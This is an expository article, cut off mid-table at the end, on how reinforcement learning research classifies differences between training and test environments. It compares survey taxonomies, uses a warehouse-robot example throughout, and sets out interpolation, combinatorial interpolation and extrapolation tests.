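# Taxonomies of train–test variation in reinforcement learning: classifying held-out conditions and finding what benchmarks leave untested

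## What a held-out condition is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to train programs to play video games and board games and to control robots. The conditions in which a program is used usually differ a little from those in which it was trained. A held-out condition is an environment setting that researchers leave out of training and then use to test whether the program can handle such differences.

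Held-out conditions can have very little in common. For example, a navigation program might be tested in a darker room or with a new destination, and a program that works in the darker room may still fail to reach the new destination. Several surveys have therefore proposed taxonomies that sort held-out conditions into kinds.

### The loop and its four components

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. For a warehouse robot that carries parcels to shelves, the agent is the control program, and the environment includes the building, shelves and floor as well as the robot's own camera and wheels.

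The two interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, meaning all the facts that matter for what happens next: where the robot stands, which way it faces, where every shelf is. The agent receives an observation, here a camera image, which shows only part of the state. It then picks an action, such as a command to the wheels. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which in this warehouse is 1 when the parcel reaches the right shelf and 0 on every other step. Then the next step begins. A run from the starting position to a delivery or a time limit is an episode, and the reward summed over an episode is the return. (Many papers give later rewards less weight. Nothing below depends on it.)

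The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network or is derived from one, and training changes the network's weights.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. When the agent receives observations instead of full states, the model also includes a function from states to observations.

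The remaining four parts can differ between the warehouse where the robot trained and the one where it works. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort environments by these four parts, though other authors use somewhat different lists.

Lighting belongs to the observation component, because changing it alters the camera image but doesn't move the robot or the shelves. Shelf layout belongs to the initial state, which includes the positions of the shelves when an episode starts. Floor friction belongs to the dynamics, because changing it means that the same wheel command from the same spot now carries the robot half a meter further. The delivery goal belongs to the reward. When only the goal changes, the building and the robot stay the same, but the trip that used to earn 1 now earns 0. Kirk and colleagues give a similar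 example for driving, in which weather and light alter the observations, the location alters the initial state, the road surface alters the dynamics and the destination alters the reward.

### Contexts and context sets

A context is a full description of one version of the warehouse, covering its lighting, layout, friction and goal. It can change only between episodes. A factor is any property that can differ between contexts, so this robot's context has four factors.

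The idea comes from *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015). In the paper's main example, the agent is a website, the environment is its visitor, and the context is the visitor's age, gender, location and device. Hallak and colleagues use a family of decision processes, one for each context, all with the same states and actions. Storing the context in the state instead would split the model into unconnected pieces, because a visitor's age does not change during a visit, so no state for one age could lead to a state for another.

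Kirk and colleagues keep the family but include the context in the state, and they give any step that would change the context probability zero. The chosen context determines all four components, and only the set of actions is the same across contexts. The agent may or may not receive the context as an input. For example, a dispatcher would normally tell the robot its delivery goal, but nobody tells it the friction of the floor.

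A floor that gets wet halfway through a delivery breaks the restriction that the context stays fixed within an episode. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes during ongoing interaction as non-stationarity, separate from differences between training and testing. Ordinary randomness, such as wheels that slip at random on one step in fifty, leaves the context the same in every episode on that floor.

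A context can also be a random seed. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, generates each level from a seed. The seed determines everything about the level, but nobody can work out individual factors, such as the position of a wall, from the number alone.

The training context set contains all the contexts used in training, and the test context set contains all those used in testing. The standard protocol for Procgen trains an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and tests it on the full range of levels. The full range includes the 200 training levels, but this hardly matters in practice because there are so many seeds. CoinRun, a platform game built the same way, has 2<sup>32</sup> of them, more than four billion. For MiniHack, a suite of dungeon tasks, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends training on a limited number of seeds, then testing on either held-out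 seeds or the full distribution.

### Zero-shot evaluation and the generalization gap

In a zero-shot evaluation, the agent gets no further training on the held-out conditions. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent as having "zero practice shots". The robot's first delivery in the new warehouse is already part of the test. Other protocols allow further training. A benchmark built on the game *Sonic the Hedgehog* let agents train for another million time steps on the test levels, so its results measure how fast an agent relearns rather than how well it performs without practice.

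The rule still allows adjustment within an episode. For example, a robot's policy with memory might detect in the first few meters that the wheels are slipping, and slow the robot down. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot, provided that nothing carries over from one test episode to the next. They give two practical reasons for studying such a strict setting. First, current methods need too much practice and make too many dangerous mistakes to learn from scratch on the job. Second, where inspectors must verify a policy before use, they would have to inspect it again after each update.

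The usual measure of what the agent loses is the generalization gap:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

Here π is the policy, C<sub>train</sub> and C<sub>test</sub> are the two context sets, and R(π, C) is the policy's average return over episodes whose contexts come from C. Since the robot earns 1 for a correct delivery and 0 otherwise, its average return is its success rate. If it succeeds in 80% of training episodes and 55% of test episodes, the gap is 25 percentage points.

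A robot that picks its actions at random might find the right shelf about 2% of the time in both the training and test warehouses. Its generalization gap would be near zero, even though the robot is useless. The gap is also exactly zero for any agent when the training and test context sets are identical.

A large gap may arise because the test warehouses are harder, not because the agent learned badly. Even a robot trained in them would then deliver fewer parcels. Conversely, easy test contexts can hide a real weakness.

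Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap reported beside it. The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose method A produces a robot that succeeds 90% of the time in training and 60% in testing, while method B's robot succeeds 60% and 55% of the time. A does better in the test warehouses, but its gap is six times as large. Someone choosing a method for a third, unfamiliar setting might reasonably pick B, because its training results better predicted its performance outside training.

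### The years of testing in the training environment

For a long time, deep reinforcement learning researchers mostly tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in, so the question of what counts as a held-out condition rarely came up. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) called this practice "customary" among the most common benchmarks. In other parts of machine learning, it would have been a clear mistake. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals et al., 2018) traces the practice to the field's formal setup, in which an agent gathers as much reward as it can and there is no separate testing stage.

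Researchers knew that in a game without randomness, a program can score well by replaying a fixed sequence of button presses, without using any information from the screen. One such program, Brute, at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. The common remedy was to add randomness at test time, for instance by starting the agent from an unusual position or by sometimes repeating its previous action. Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy in small mazes and found that it did not reliably prevent or even detect overfitting, in which an agent fits the particulars of its training environments at the expense of performance elsewhere.

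Their maze experiments also showed that training scores reveal little about how agents will perform on unseen mazes. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, and the best agents in every case reached the highest possible training reward. Results on unseen mazes varied drastically, and agents trained on only 10 did badly. In another experiment, they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward, so there was no general rule to learn. Agents with few training mazes still scored close to the maximum on those mazes, which they could only have done by memorizing them. Cobbe and colleagues found much the same in CoinRun, where agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000.

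Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent to score 302 in Breakout, a game of batting a ball at a wall of bricks. When they added a rectangle or some lines to the picture without changing the rules, the agent's score fell to between 0 and 3.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player earns reward by moving along the line segments of a grid. When they started the agent with one segment already filled in, its reward dropped by an order of magnitude, even though the change put it, if anything, closer to finishing the level.

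In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, reported that an agent trained in the default mode scored 31.4 there but 15.8 in a mode where some cars speed up and slow down. A fresh agent trained in the second mode scored 29.9. The second mode's greater difficulty might therefore explain a point or two of the drop, and the rest comes from what the first agent failed to learn.

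### Two questions about every held-out condition

All three agents failed after a small change, but each change affected a different component. The lines in Breakout altered the observation, the filled segment in Amidar altered the initial state, and the cars in Freeway altered the dynamics. Training an agent to handle background lines would not by itself prepare it for cars that change speed. Held-out conditions should therefore be classified first by the component they change.

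Some experiments still change several conditions at once. *Where It Breaks* (2026) reports on an agent trained to play Pac-Man that cleared 77 of 96 games in one configuration and none of 96 in the next. Between the two, the maze changed in shape and size, and the number of ordinary pellets to collect rose from 118 to 192, so readers cannot tell from the score alone which change caused the failure.

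Wibowo and colleagues compared methods on published benchmarks and in their own small grid worlds. The ranking of the methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best under every change. They conclude that anyone who calls an agent robust should name the changes it was tested under.

The second question is how the test values relate to the training values. Suppose the robot trained on floors with friction between 0.4 and 0.8. Tests at 0.6 and 0.1 both change only the dynamics, and both use a floor the robot has never driven on, but 0.6 is inside the training range (interpolation) and 0.1 is far outside it (extrapolation). A test can also combine familiar values in a new way, such as a slippery floor with dim lighting when training included each only without the other. Jeen tested both interpolation and extrapolation in one experiment with simulated walking robots. Training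 scaled the robots' mass and damping to 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values, and testing used 1.0 times for interpolation and 2.0 times for extrapolation.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varied the physics of six simple control tasks and found extrapolation harder than interpolation, though two ordinary algorithms interpolated fairly well. A test that stays close to the training conditions can therefore overstate how well an agent generalizes. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this problem with language models trained by reinforcement learning. Training on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same score as training on its test questions, so the split hardly tested generalization. The same methods struggled when the researchers shifted the distribution of questions, varied the difficulty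 or posed counterfactual versions. For agents that manage communication networks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends holding out whole scenarios, such as link failures and days of heavy load, as well as random seeds.

The claim that a robot generalizes does not specify what changed between training and testing, or by how much. Suppose a buyer with a dusty, slippery warehouse hears that a robot generalizes with a gap of only 5 points between training and test performance. That gap may have been measured on new shelf layouts with the same dry floor, or on floors only slightly smoother than those in training. To decide whether to buy the robot, the buyer needs a result for changed dynamics, with friction lower than any the robot trained on.

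## Deciding which part of the environment changed

The four-part list of Kirk and colleagues (observation, initial state, dynamics and reward) is one of several. A slippery floor counts as a change in the dynamics on all of them, but the classification of a repainted wall depends on the list. When a paper reports that an agent copes with changed observations, the reader needs to know which list it uses.

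### What each list is for

Kirk and colleagues built their list to sort benchmarks by which of the four components can differ between contexts in each environment. A practical problem often involves changes in several components. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot, for example, usually changes the dynamics, the observations and the starting states, but probably not the reward. In medicine, where each patient is a context, they count different reactions to a treatment as dynamics variation and different measurements as state variation, though another author might well call a measurement an observation.

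Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly covers methods for making agents generalize, and sorts them by what they modify: the rewards, the states, the transition probabilities or the policy's choice of actions. Methods that modify only the training algorithm form a separate class. Each of the four modifications is a function that takes the history so far and replaces the real value with an altered one, such as an altered reward. A researcher can also apply such a function to a finished policy, which turns a training method into a test. Korkmaz writes the training modification as a subscript and the test modification as a superscript, so G<sub>S</sub><sup>π</sup> means training on altered states and testing with altered action choices. For example, an agent might train on cropped and shifted images and then be tested with random actions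 mixed into its play.

Korkmaz's scheme has no separate class for starting states, and its state class includes changes to images, which Kirk and colleagues would call observation variation. A label can also depend on a layer's position in the network. Korkmaz counts a layer of random weights as a state modification if it is the first layer, because it then acts like noise on the input, but as a change to the training algorithm if it is deeper.

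*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) classifies changes in the environment with safety in mind. Its example is an automated warehouse vehicle that must reach its destination without collisions. The paper lists hazards that were absent from the vehicle's training, including workers, other robots, a changed layout, an unusual starting position and noisy sensors. It traces each hazard to one or two elements of the decision process: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards or the distribution of starting states. This is meant to make hazards easier for engineers to detect and handle. Because the model has no observation function and the agent observes the state directly, a noisy sensor has to be classified under one of these five elements, even when nothing else in the warehouse has changed.

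*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for comparing algorithms under disturbances and sorts the disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. Three of the six sources are familiar: observation, dynamics and reward (which here includes safety costs).

Chen and colleagues add action, latency and semantic shifts. An action shift alters a command after the policy has chosen it, as a badly calibrated motor would. A latency shift delays observations or actions, or changes how often the agent can act. They treat latency separately because it doesn't clearly belong to any one component. If a robot's wheels respond three steps late, its next position depends on a command from three steps ago. The usual model assumes that only the current state and action matter, so it fails here unless the state also includes recent commands.

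A semantic shift changes the scene or the structure of the task, for example through new colors, lighting, distracting objects or a moved goal. This category overlaps with the others. Chen and colleagues note that color and camera changes act mainly through the observation, while moving a goal or an object may also alter the dynamics and the reward. They don't list starting states as a separate source of variation, so a rearranged shelf would probably count as a semantic shift.

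### Five factors from a single step

Wibowo and colleagues derive their components from one step of interaction. The step involves five quantities: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. By the chain rule of probability, the joint probability of all five is a product in which each quantity depends on the ones before it. Two assumptions then shorten the product. The next state depends on the current state and the action, but not on what the camera showed. The reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, but again not on the camera image. This leaves:

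$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor is a place where training and test conditions can differ. For the warehouse robot, they are as follows:

- p(s) is the probability of a state. It counts as a separate component only at the start of an episode, when it describes where the robot and the shelves are. At every later step, the state is simply what the previous step produced.
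- p(o | s) describes how a state becomes a camera image.
- p(a | s, o) describes how the robot picks an action. The robot need not know the full state, although s appears in the formula.
- p(s′ | s, a) describes what happens next, such as how far the robot rolls after a given wheel command.
- p(r | s, a, s′) describes what the robot earns for it.

Restricting p(s) to starting states prevents a common confusion between a change in the dynamics and a change in the states. On a slippery floor, the robot may slide into corners it never visited in training and so meet new states. But its starting states are the same as before, so Wibowo and colleagues count only a change in the dynamics.

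The action factor contains the policy that the researcher wants to test. Training changes the policy constantly, and Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift. They do count a change in policy implementation, which is how a device carries out the policy. For example, engineers often round a network's numbers so that it runs on a cheaper chip. Suppose the network gives "turn left" a score of 0.52 and "turn right" a score of 0.49. Rounded to one decimal place, both scores are 0.5, and the robot may now turn right, even though the warehouse and the trained weights are the same. This change would not fall under any of the other four factors.

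### The change, its timing and its effects

Wibowo and colleagues separate three pieces of information that authors often mix together: what changed, when it changed and what researchers observed as a result. One or more of the five components can change between training and testing, during ongoing interaction, or both. To specify a shift, an author must say which components changed and when, not just report results such as different routes through the warehouse or lower returns.

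Suppose the robot's success rate falls from 80% to 55%. Worn wheels, a new layout or a dirty lens could each cause this drop. It's also possible that the environment didn't change. If the robot learned its policy from a fixed log of past deliveries, it may later drive into aisles that the log barely covers. Researchers often call this a distributional shift too, because the new data differ from the old. Wibowo and colleagues exclude it because the building, the robot and the task haven't changed.

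When objects in the environment move, the dynamics have shifted only if the rule governing their motion has changed. If obstacles advance one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent sees something different at every step, but there is no shift. The dynamics shift if the researcher makes the obstacles move randomly or two cells at a time instead.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to infer the cause of a change from data. An agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time at the start of an episode, now because it is on the right, so the distribution of first images is the same even though two components changed. The mirroring may become apparent only when the agent moves and the picture shifts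 the wrong way.

In a planned experiment, researchers know what they changed, such as the camera position, so they can classify the change from the start. Wibowo and colleagues leave diagnosing unknown changes as an open problem.

### Six borderline cases

Even when it is clear what changed, the label can depend on the scheme. The table applies three of the schemes to six changes. Under Kirk and colleagues' scheme, the labels for action noise and the new arm follow from their definition of dynamics.

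| What differs in testing | Kirk and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (RobustRLlib) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted background | Observation | Initial state | Semantic, mainly through observation |
| Lights that move during the episode | Observation | Dynamics | Semantic, mainly through observation |
| Moved camera | Observation | Observation | Semantic, mainly through observation |
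| Noise added to actions | Dynamics | Dynamics | Action |
| New robot arm | Dynamics | Dynamics and initial state | Dynamics |
| Relocated goal | Reward | Initial state | Semantic |

No row has the same label in all three columns. The row for the new arm comes closest. In the experiment that Wibowo and colleagues classify, researchers trained a policy on one model of robot arm and tested it on two others. The control software accepted the same commands with the same meaning for every arm, so the set of actions did not change. But arms with different proportions can move differently in response to the same command, which is a change in the dynamics. The new arms looked different too, so Wibowo and colleagues also label this a change in the initial state.

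For action noise, the label depends on what the letter a stands for. The policy chooses an action a, the noise turns it into ã, and the environment responds to ã. If a means the chosen action, then everything after the choice belongs to the environment, and the noise becomes part of the dynamics:

$$p_{\text{noisy}}(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} A(\tilde a\mid s,a)\;p(s'\mid s,\tilde a)$$

Here A(ã | s, a) is the probability that the noise turns a into ã. If the command "forward" turns into "left" one time in ten, the chance that "forward" moves the robot one cell ahead falls from 1 to 0.9. If a instead means the action the wheels carry out, the floor and wheels work as before, and the noise changes how that action is produced. Wibowo and colleagues use the chosen action when they classify a noise experiment, although they refer to the "executed action" when they introduce the factor. Korkmaz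 classifies random actions during training as a change to the policy. Chen and colleagues avoid the question by putting altered commands in a separate category.

An experiment that moves the goal can count as a test of reward variation in one survey and of layout variation in another. Kirk and colleagues put goals under reward, as in their driving example. Wibowo and colleagues classify the new layout as a change in initial state if the mark has moved but the rule, such as "earn 1 on reaching the marked spot," is the same. They count the reward as changed only when the same outcome earns a different amount, for instance when the penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1.

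### Why the schemes disagree

Most of these disagreements arise because the line between state and observation is a modeling choice. Suppose the warehouse walls were white in training and are green in testing. In one model, the state contains only positions and the observation function adds the wall color, so the observation function has changed. In another, the state also includes the wall color, so the starting state has changed and the observation function is the same throughout. Both models produce the same images, movements and rewards, so no experiment in the warehouse could show that one is right and the other wrong.

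If a moving lamp's position is part of the state, its movement is part of the dynamics, so a lamp that moves in a new way changes the dynamics. A researcher could instead treat this as a change in the observation function by including the lamp's route in the context and a clock in the state.

Kirk and colleagues include the context in the state, so their formal definition, taken literally, makes every held-out condition a change in the starting state, including new friction and new goals. They avoid this problem by labelling each change according to which function uses the part of the context that changed. Friction enters the function that produces the next state, so a change in friction is dynamics variation.

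Wibowo and colleagues classify a change by where it occurs. Anything in the scene when the episode begins, including wall color, belongs to the initial state, while the camera's position, angle and field of view belong to the observation. Kirk and colleagues in effect classify a change by its consequences, so wall color would belong to the observation because it alters the image but not where the robot goes or what reward it receives.

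The block MDP assumption, which Kirk and colleagues discuss, makes the second approach more precise. It assumes that a smaller set of states underlies the images and behaves the same way. These states leave out wall color if it doesn't affect movement or reward. They would have to include shelf color if the robot had to deliver each parcel to whichever shelf is red.

Each convention groups changes that agents handle very differently. Wibowo and colleagues give new weather and new road layouts the same label, but in a driving benchmark one method kept its full return under mild weather changes and lost about 96% of it on new road layouts. Kirk and colleagues give recolored scenes and moved cameras the same label, but in a benchmark of hand movements another method succeeded 60% of the time after a severe recoloring and only 16% after a severe camera change.

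The choice also affects which gaps a survey finds. Wibowo and colleagues mapped eleven experimental protocols to their components and found no observation change among them. Yet one of those protocols tested agents on new background colors, which Kirk and colleagues would count as observation variation.

Kirk and colleagues' convention seems more useful for most purposes because it separates repainting a warehouse from rearranging it, and a robot needs different skills to cope with each. But Wibowo and colleagues' convention is just as consistent, and readers will come across both.

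### Reporting the physical change first

Authors can avoid most of this confusion by describing the physical change first, then giving the label and the scheme it comes from. For example, they might write, "We trained with white walls and tested with green walls, which is observation variation in the scheme of Kirk and colleagues and an initial-state shift in that of Wibowo and colleagues." A reader who prefers another scheme can relabel the experiment from this description, but not from a phrase like "robust to observation shift," which doesn't specify what changed.

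The description should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the change. RobustRLlib has a useful template that lists each disturbance's source, the quantity it affects (such as gravity), how it is built, its size, how often the software draws a new value, an optional schedule and a random seed.

How often the value changes can matter a lot, though it is easy to leave out. Suppose a distance sensor is wrong by up to 10 cm. If the error is new at every step, the robot can mostly cancel it by averaging several readings. Averaging doesn't help when the error stays the same for a whole episode, and the size of the error is then part of the context.

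*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats each environmental change as an intervention, in which something outside the system alters a variable, for instance by shifting an object a fixed distance. It distinguishes domain shifts, which change the environment, from task shifts, which change the objective. This division is too coarse to replace component labels, since it puts lighting, layout and friction in one category. It does help with relocated goals, because an author who uses it has to say whether the target moved or the agent received a different instruction.

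A single physical change can also affect several components, as the new robot arm did, and the author should then list all of them. The author should also note how the model represents workers or other robots in the warehouse. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model can include other agents in the dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues add that the right label depends on whether the model describes the environment from one agent's point of view or describes all the agents jointly.

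Below, component labels without a named scheme are those of Kirk and colleagues.

### When the available actions change

Most of the schemes have no category for a change in the set of available actions, such as when a robot gets a new tool. Kirk and colleagues assume that the set of actions is the same in every context. Wibowo and colleagues' policy-implementation component covers changes in how a device chooses among existing actions, and the action shifts in RobustRLlib distort existing commands. Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the agent's decision. Haider and colleagues are the exception, since the set of actions is one of their five elements.

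A practical reason to hold the actions fixed is that a policy network for a fixed menu of actions commonly has one output per action. If such a network trained with ten tools, it has no output for an eleventh, so the researcher can't test the network with that tool.

Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by making the list of available actions an input to the policy. Their agent first receives recordings of what each action does, made outside the task. For a tool, these might be videos of it interacting with various objects. One network compresses the recordings of each action into a short list of numbers, c. The policy then gives every available action a score f, based on its numbers and the current state, and turns the scores into probabilities:

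$$\pi(a_i\mid s,\mathcal{A}) = \frac{e^{f(c_i,\,s)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(c_j,\,s)}}$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of available actions. The policy scores every action with the same function, so it can handle an eleventh tool once it has recordings of that tool.

In one of their test environments, an agent crosses a maze with lava by choosing among skills, each a fixed sequence of five moves. With four directions, there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible skills. The agent trains with about half of them, the researchers use a quarter to tune the method, and the final test uses the rest. Beforehand, the agent sees what each skill does in an empty grid. In other environments, the agent chooses tools for physics puzzles, stacks unfamiliar shapes or recommends new articles.

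Jain and colleagues found that ordinary training made the policy overfit to particular actions, so they gave the agent a different random subset of the training actions in each episode and rewarded it for varying its choices. The policy could then use actions it had never trained with. They call the test zero-shot, but the agent gets information about the new actions in advance, which makes the test easier than one in which a robot encounters a slippery floor without warning.

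The recordings can take a lot of work to make. Jain and colleagues used 45 per action in the physics puzzles, according to *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo, 2025), which presents a method designed to need far fewer. The method compares recordings to find what those of the same action have in common, and it creates artificial actions during training so that the policy doesn't rely too heavily on the real ones. It outperformed earlier methods on several tasks when recordings were scarce. Alchihabi and colleagues still describe unseen actions as relatively underexplored.

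Without such information about the new actions, policies tolerate very little change. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) tested whether trained agents could cross a maze after a change to their actuators, the parts that move them. One method kept most of its performance with two extra actuators, but only in a maze whose actions had a regular structure. Every method failed with four extra actuators.

Every method also failed when the researchers shuffled the existing actuators. Unlike adding actuators, shuffling them leaves the agent with the same commands and changes only their effects, so it is dynamics variation under Kirk and colleagues' definition. The classification is again a modeling choice. If a robot's action is "use the tool in slot 3" and someone puts a different tool in that slot, the set of actions is unchanged, but an old action has a new effect.

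Other work on changing actions lets the agent keep learning after the change, so it doesn't test zero-shot generalization. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025), an agent faces a series of tasks with different sets of actions. Its policy works with an internal representation of actions, which a separate decoder turns into real commands. When the set of actions changes, the agent explores the new set and adapts the decoder.

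*The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin et al., 2026) goes further and lets the agent learn what form its actions should take. A network outputs sequences of bytes, a decoder converts them into values, and the environment determines whether it can execute each value. The same setup learned to produce a whole-number command in one task, a two-part control signal in another and a decimal force in a third. The researchers trained it on each task separately, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on one kind of action could use another.

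## Deciding how test values relate to training values

After identifying the component that changed, a researcher has to compare its test values with its training values. If a robot trained with friction between 0.4 and 0.8, a test at 0.6 is within the training range, while a test at 0.1 is outside it.

Kirk and colleagues explain how to do this in controllable environments, where the researcher can set each factor directly. For each factor, the researcher trains on one value, a few values or a wide range, and then tests either inside or outside what training covered. (In a seed-generated environment, the researcher can choose only how many seeds to train on.)

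### Ordered and unordered factors

An ordinal factor, such as friction, mass or the number of shelves, has values in a natural order. Any test value between the lowest and highest training values counts as inside the training range, even if the agent never trained on it. If a robot trains on friction from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.7 to 0.8, a test at 0.6 is still interpolation, despite the gap.

A cardinal factor, such as the type of parcel, has no order. If the robot trained with boxes and tubes, no third type lies between them, so any other type is extrapolation. A test with boxes or tubes can still be new to the robot, but only if it combines them with another factor in a way that training did not.

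To apply these rules, the researcher first checks each factor separately. If any ordinal value lies beyond the training extremes, or any cardinal value is new, the test is extrapolation, even if the rest of the context is familiar. Otherwise, the researcher checks the combination of values. The test is interpolation if training combined the factors in that part of their ranges, and combinatorial interpolation if it did not.

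Suppose the robot carried boxes on floors with friction from 0.4 to 0.8, but carried tubes only on floors from 0.6 to 0.8:

| Test parcel | Test friction | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.5 | Interpolation |
| Tube | 0.7 | Interpolation |
| Tube | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| Box | 0.1 | Extrapolation (ordinal factor) |
| Sack | 0.7 | Extrapolation (cardinal factor) |
| Sack | 0.1 | Extrapolation (both factors) |

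### Where a new combination stops being interpolation

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the three relations with two ordinal factors, friction f and gravity g. In each training context, one factor equals 1 and the other is anywhere from 0.5 to 1. On a chart with f on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical axis, the training contexts form two edges of a square that meet at (1, 1).

Their text defines combinatorial interpolation with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training contexts. To draw it, put a pin at every training context and stretch a rubber band around the pins. Here the band forms a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5):

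$$\text{Hull} = \{(f,g) : f\le 1,\; g\le 1,\; f+g\ge 1.5\}$$

They then give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) as examples of combinatorial interpolation. The points' coordinates sum to 1.0 and 1.4, so both lie outside the triangle and would be extrapolation by the hull definition.

The examples do fit a different region, the product of the ranges. This is the whole square of pairs in which f and g are both between 0.5 and 1.

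| Test context (f, g) | In the hull? | In the product of the ranges? | Label from Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Yes | Yes | Interpolation |
| (0.8, 0.8) | Yes | Yes | Not among their examples |
| (0.5, 0.9) | No | Yes | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) | No | Yes | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | No | No | Extrapolation |
| (1.1, 1.5) | No | No | Extrapolation |

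The diagram's caption also fits the product, since it describes values that training covered separately but never together. The conflict is probably a slip in wording, but it affects many tests. With two factors, the hull is a triangle that covers only half of the square. If n factors each vary alone from a shared corner, the hull fills 1/n! of the box, which is a sixth for three factors and less than 1% for five. Nearly every new combination would then count as extrapolation.

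Another drawback of the hull is that it depends on the scale of each factor. The context (0.7, 0.75) lies outside the triangle because its sum is 1.45. If the researcher records the logarithms of friction and gravity instead, the slanted edge becomes f × g = 0.5, and the same context lies inside because 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. The product of the ranges contains the same contexts on both scales. Below, combinatorial interpolation means that a new combination lies within this product.

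Other papers use these terms differently. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies regression problems with the same L-shaped training data, such as predicting the effect of a drug combination from the effects of single drugs. Its test region is also the product of the ranges, but it calls the task "combinatorial extrapolation." *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins and colleagues, 2022) calls a test interpolation if at least part of the context lies within the training distribution, and extrapolation only if the whole context lies outside it. By that rule, (0.2, 0.5) would be interpolation, because its gravity value lies within the training distribution. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking the values as well as the labels.

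### The number of training contexts and the width of the range

Two tests with the same label can still differ in difficulty, because training can cover a region thinly or densely. Five evenly spaced training floors between 0.4 and 0.8 are 0.1 apart, so a test floor in this range can be up to 0.05 from the nearest training floor. With 500 training floors, the maximum distance is about 0.0004. Kirk and colleagues expect extra contexts to make a test easier even when the shape of the region doesn't change. Extra practice in the same contexts helps only up to a point, because it adds little variety.

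In the friction and gravity example, the robot never trains with both factors reduced at once. Suppose it has to learn how well its wheels grip, and the true rule is f × g, where f is friction and g is gravity. The rule f + g − 1 fits every training context equally well, because both rules give f when g is 1 and g when f is 1. At (0.5, 0.5), the true grip is 0.25, but the wrong rule gives 0. Adding more training contexts that reduce only one factor at a time could never distinguish the two rules.

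Widening the training lines into bands could distinguish the two rules. If gravity also drops to 0.9 while friction varies, training includes friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9, where one rule gives 0.45 and the other gives 0.4. Without such data, an agent needs a built-in assumption that favors the right rule. Šola and colleagues prove that a regression model can recover the joint effects of variables from data in which they change one at a time, but only under assumptions about how the variables interact and how noise enters.

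A wider training range should help with extrapolation too. For example, Kirk and colleagues expect an agent facing a new number of familiar objects to do better if the number varied in training than if it was always the same, even when the test number lies outside the training range in both cases.

The evidence on the width of the training region is less clear. Benjamins and colleagues trained agents on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They varied the pole's length and the time between updates, and compared three training regions: a full box, an L with some width, and an L made of thin lines. They also compared agents that received the context values as extra input with agents that did not. The agents with context values coped with more of the long update intervals, most clearly after training on the thin lines. The researchers call this counterintuitive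 because they expected a larger training region to improve performance outside it.

### The boxes of Packer and colleagues

Packer and colleagues built an early and systematic test of interpolation and extrapolation in 2018. They made three versions of each environment:

- The deterministic version (D) keeps every factor at its default value.
- The random version (R) draws each factor from an interval around the default, so the contexts fill a box.
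- The extreme version (E) draws each factor from two intervals, one just below the R interval and one just above it.

For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk 20 meters, the values were:

| Factor | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
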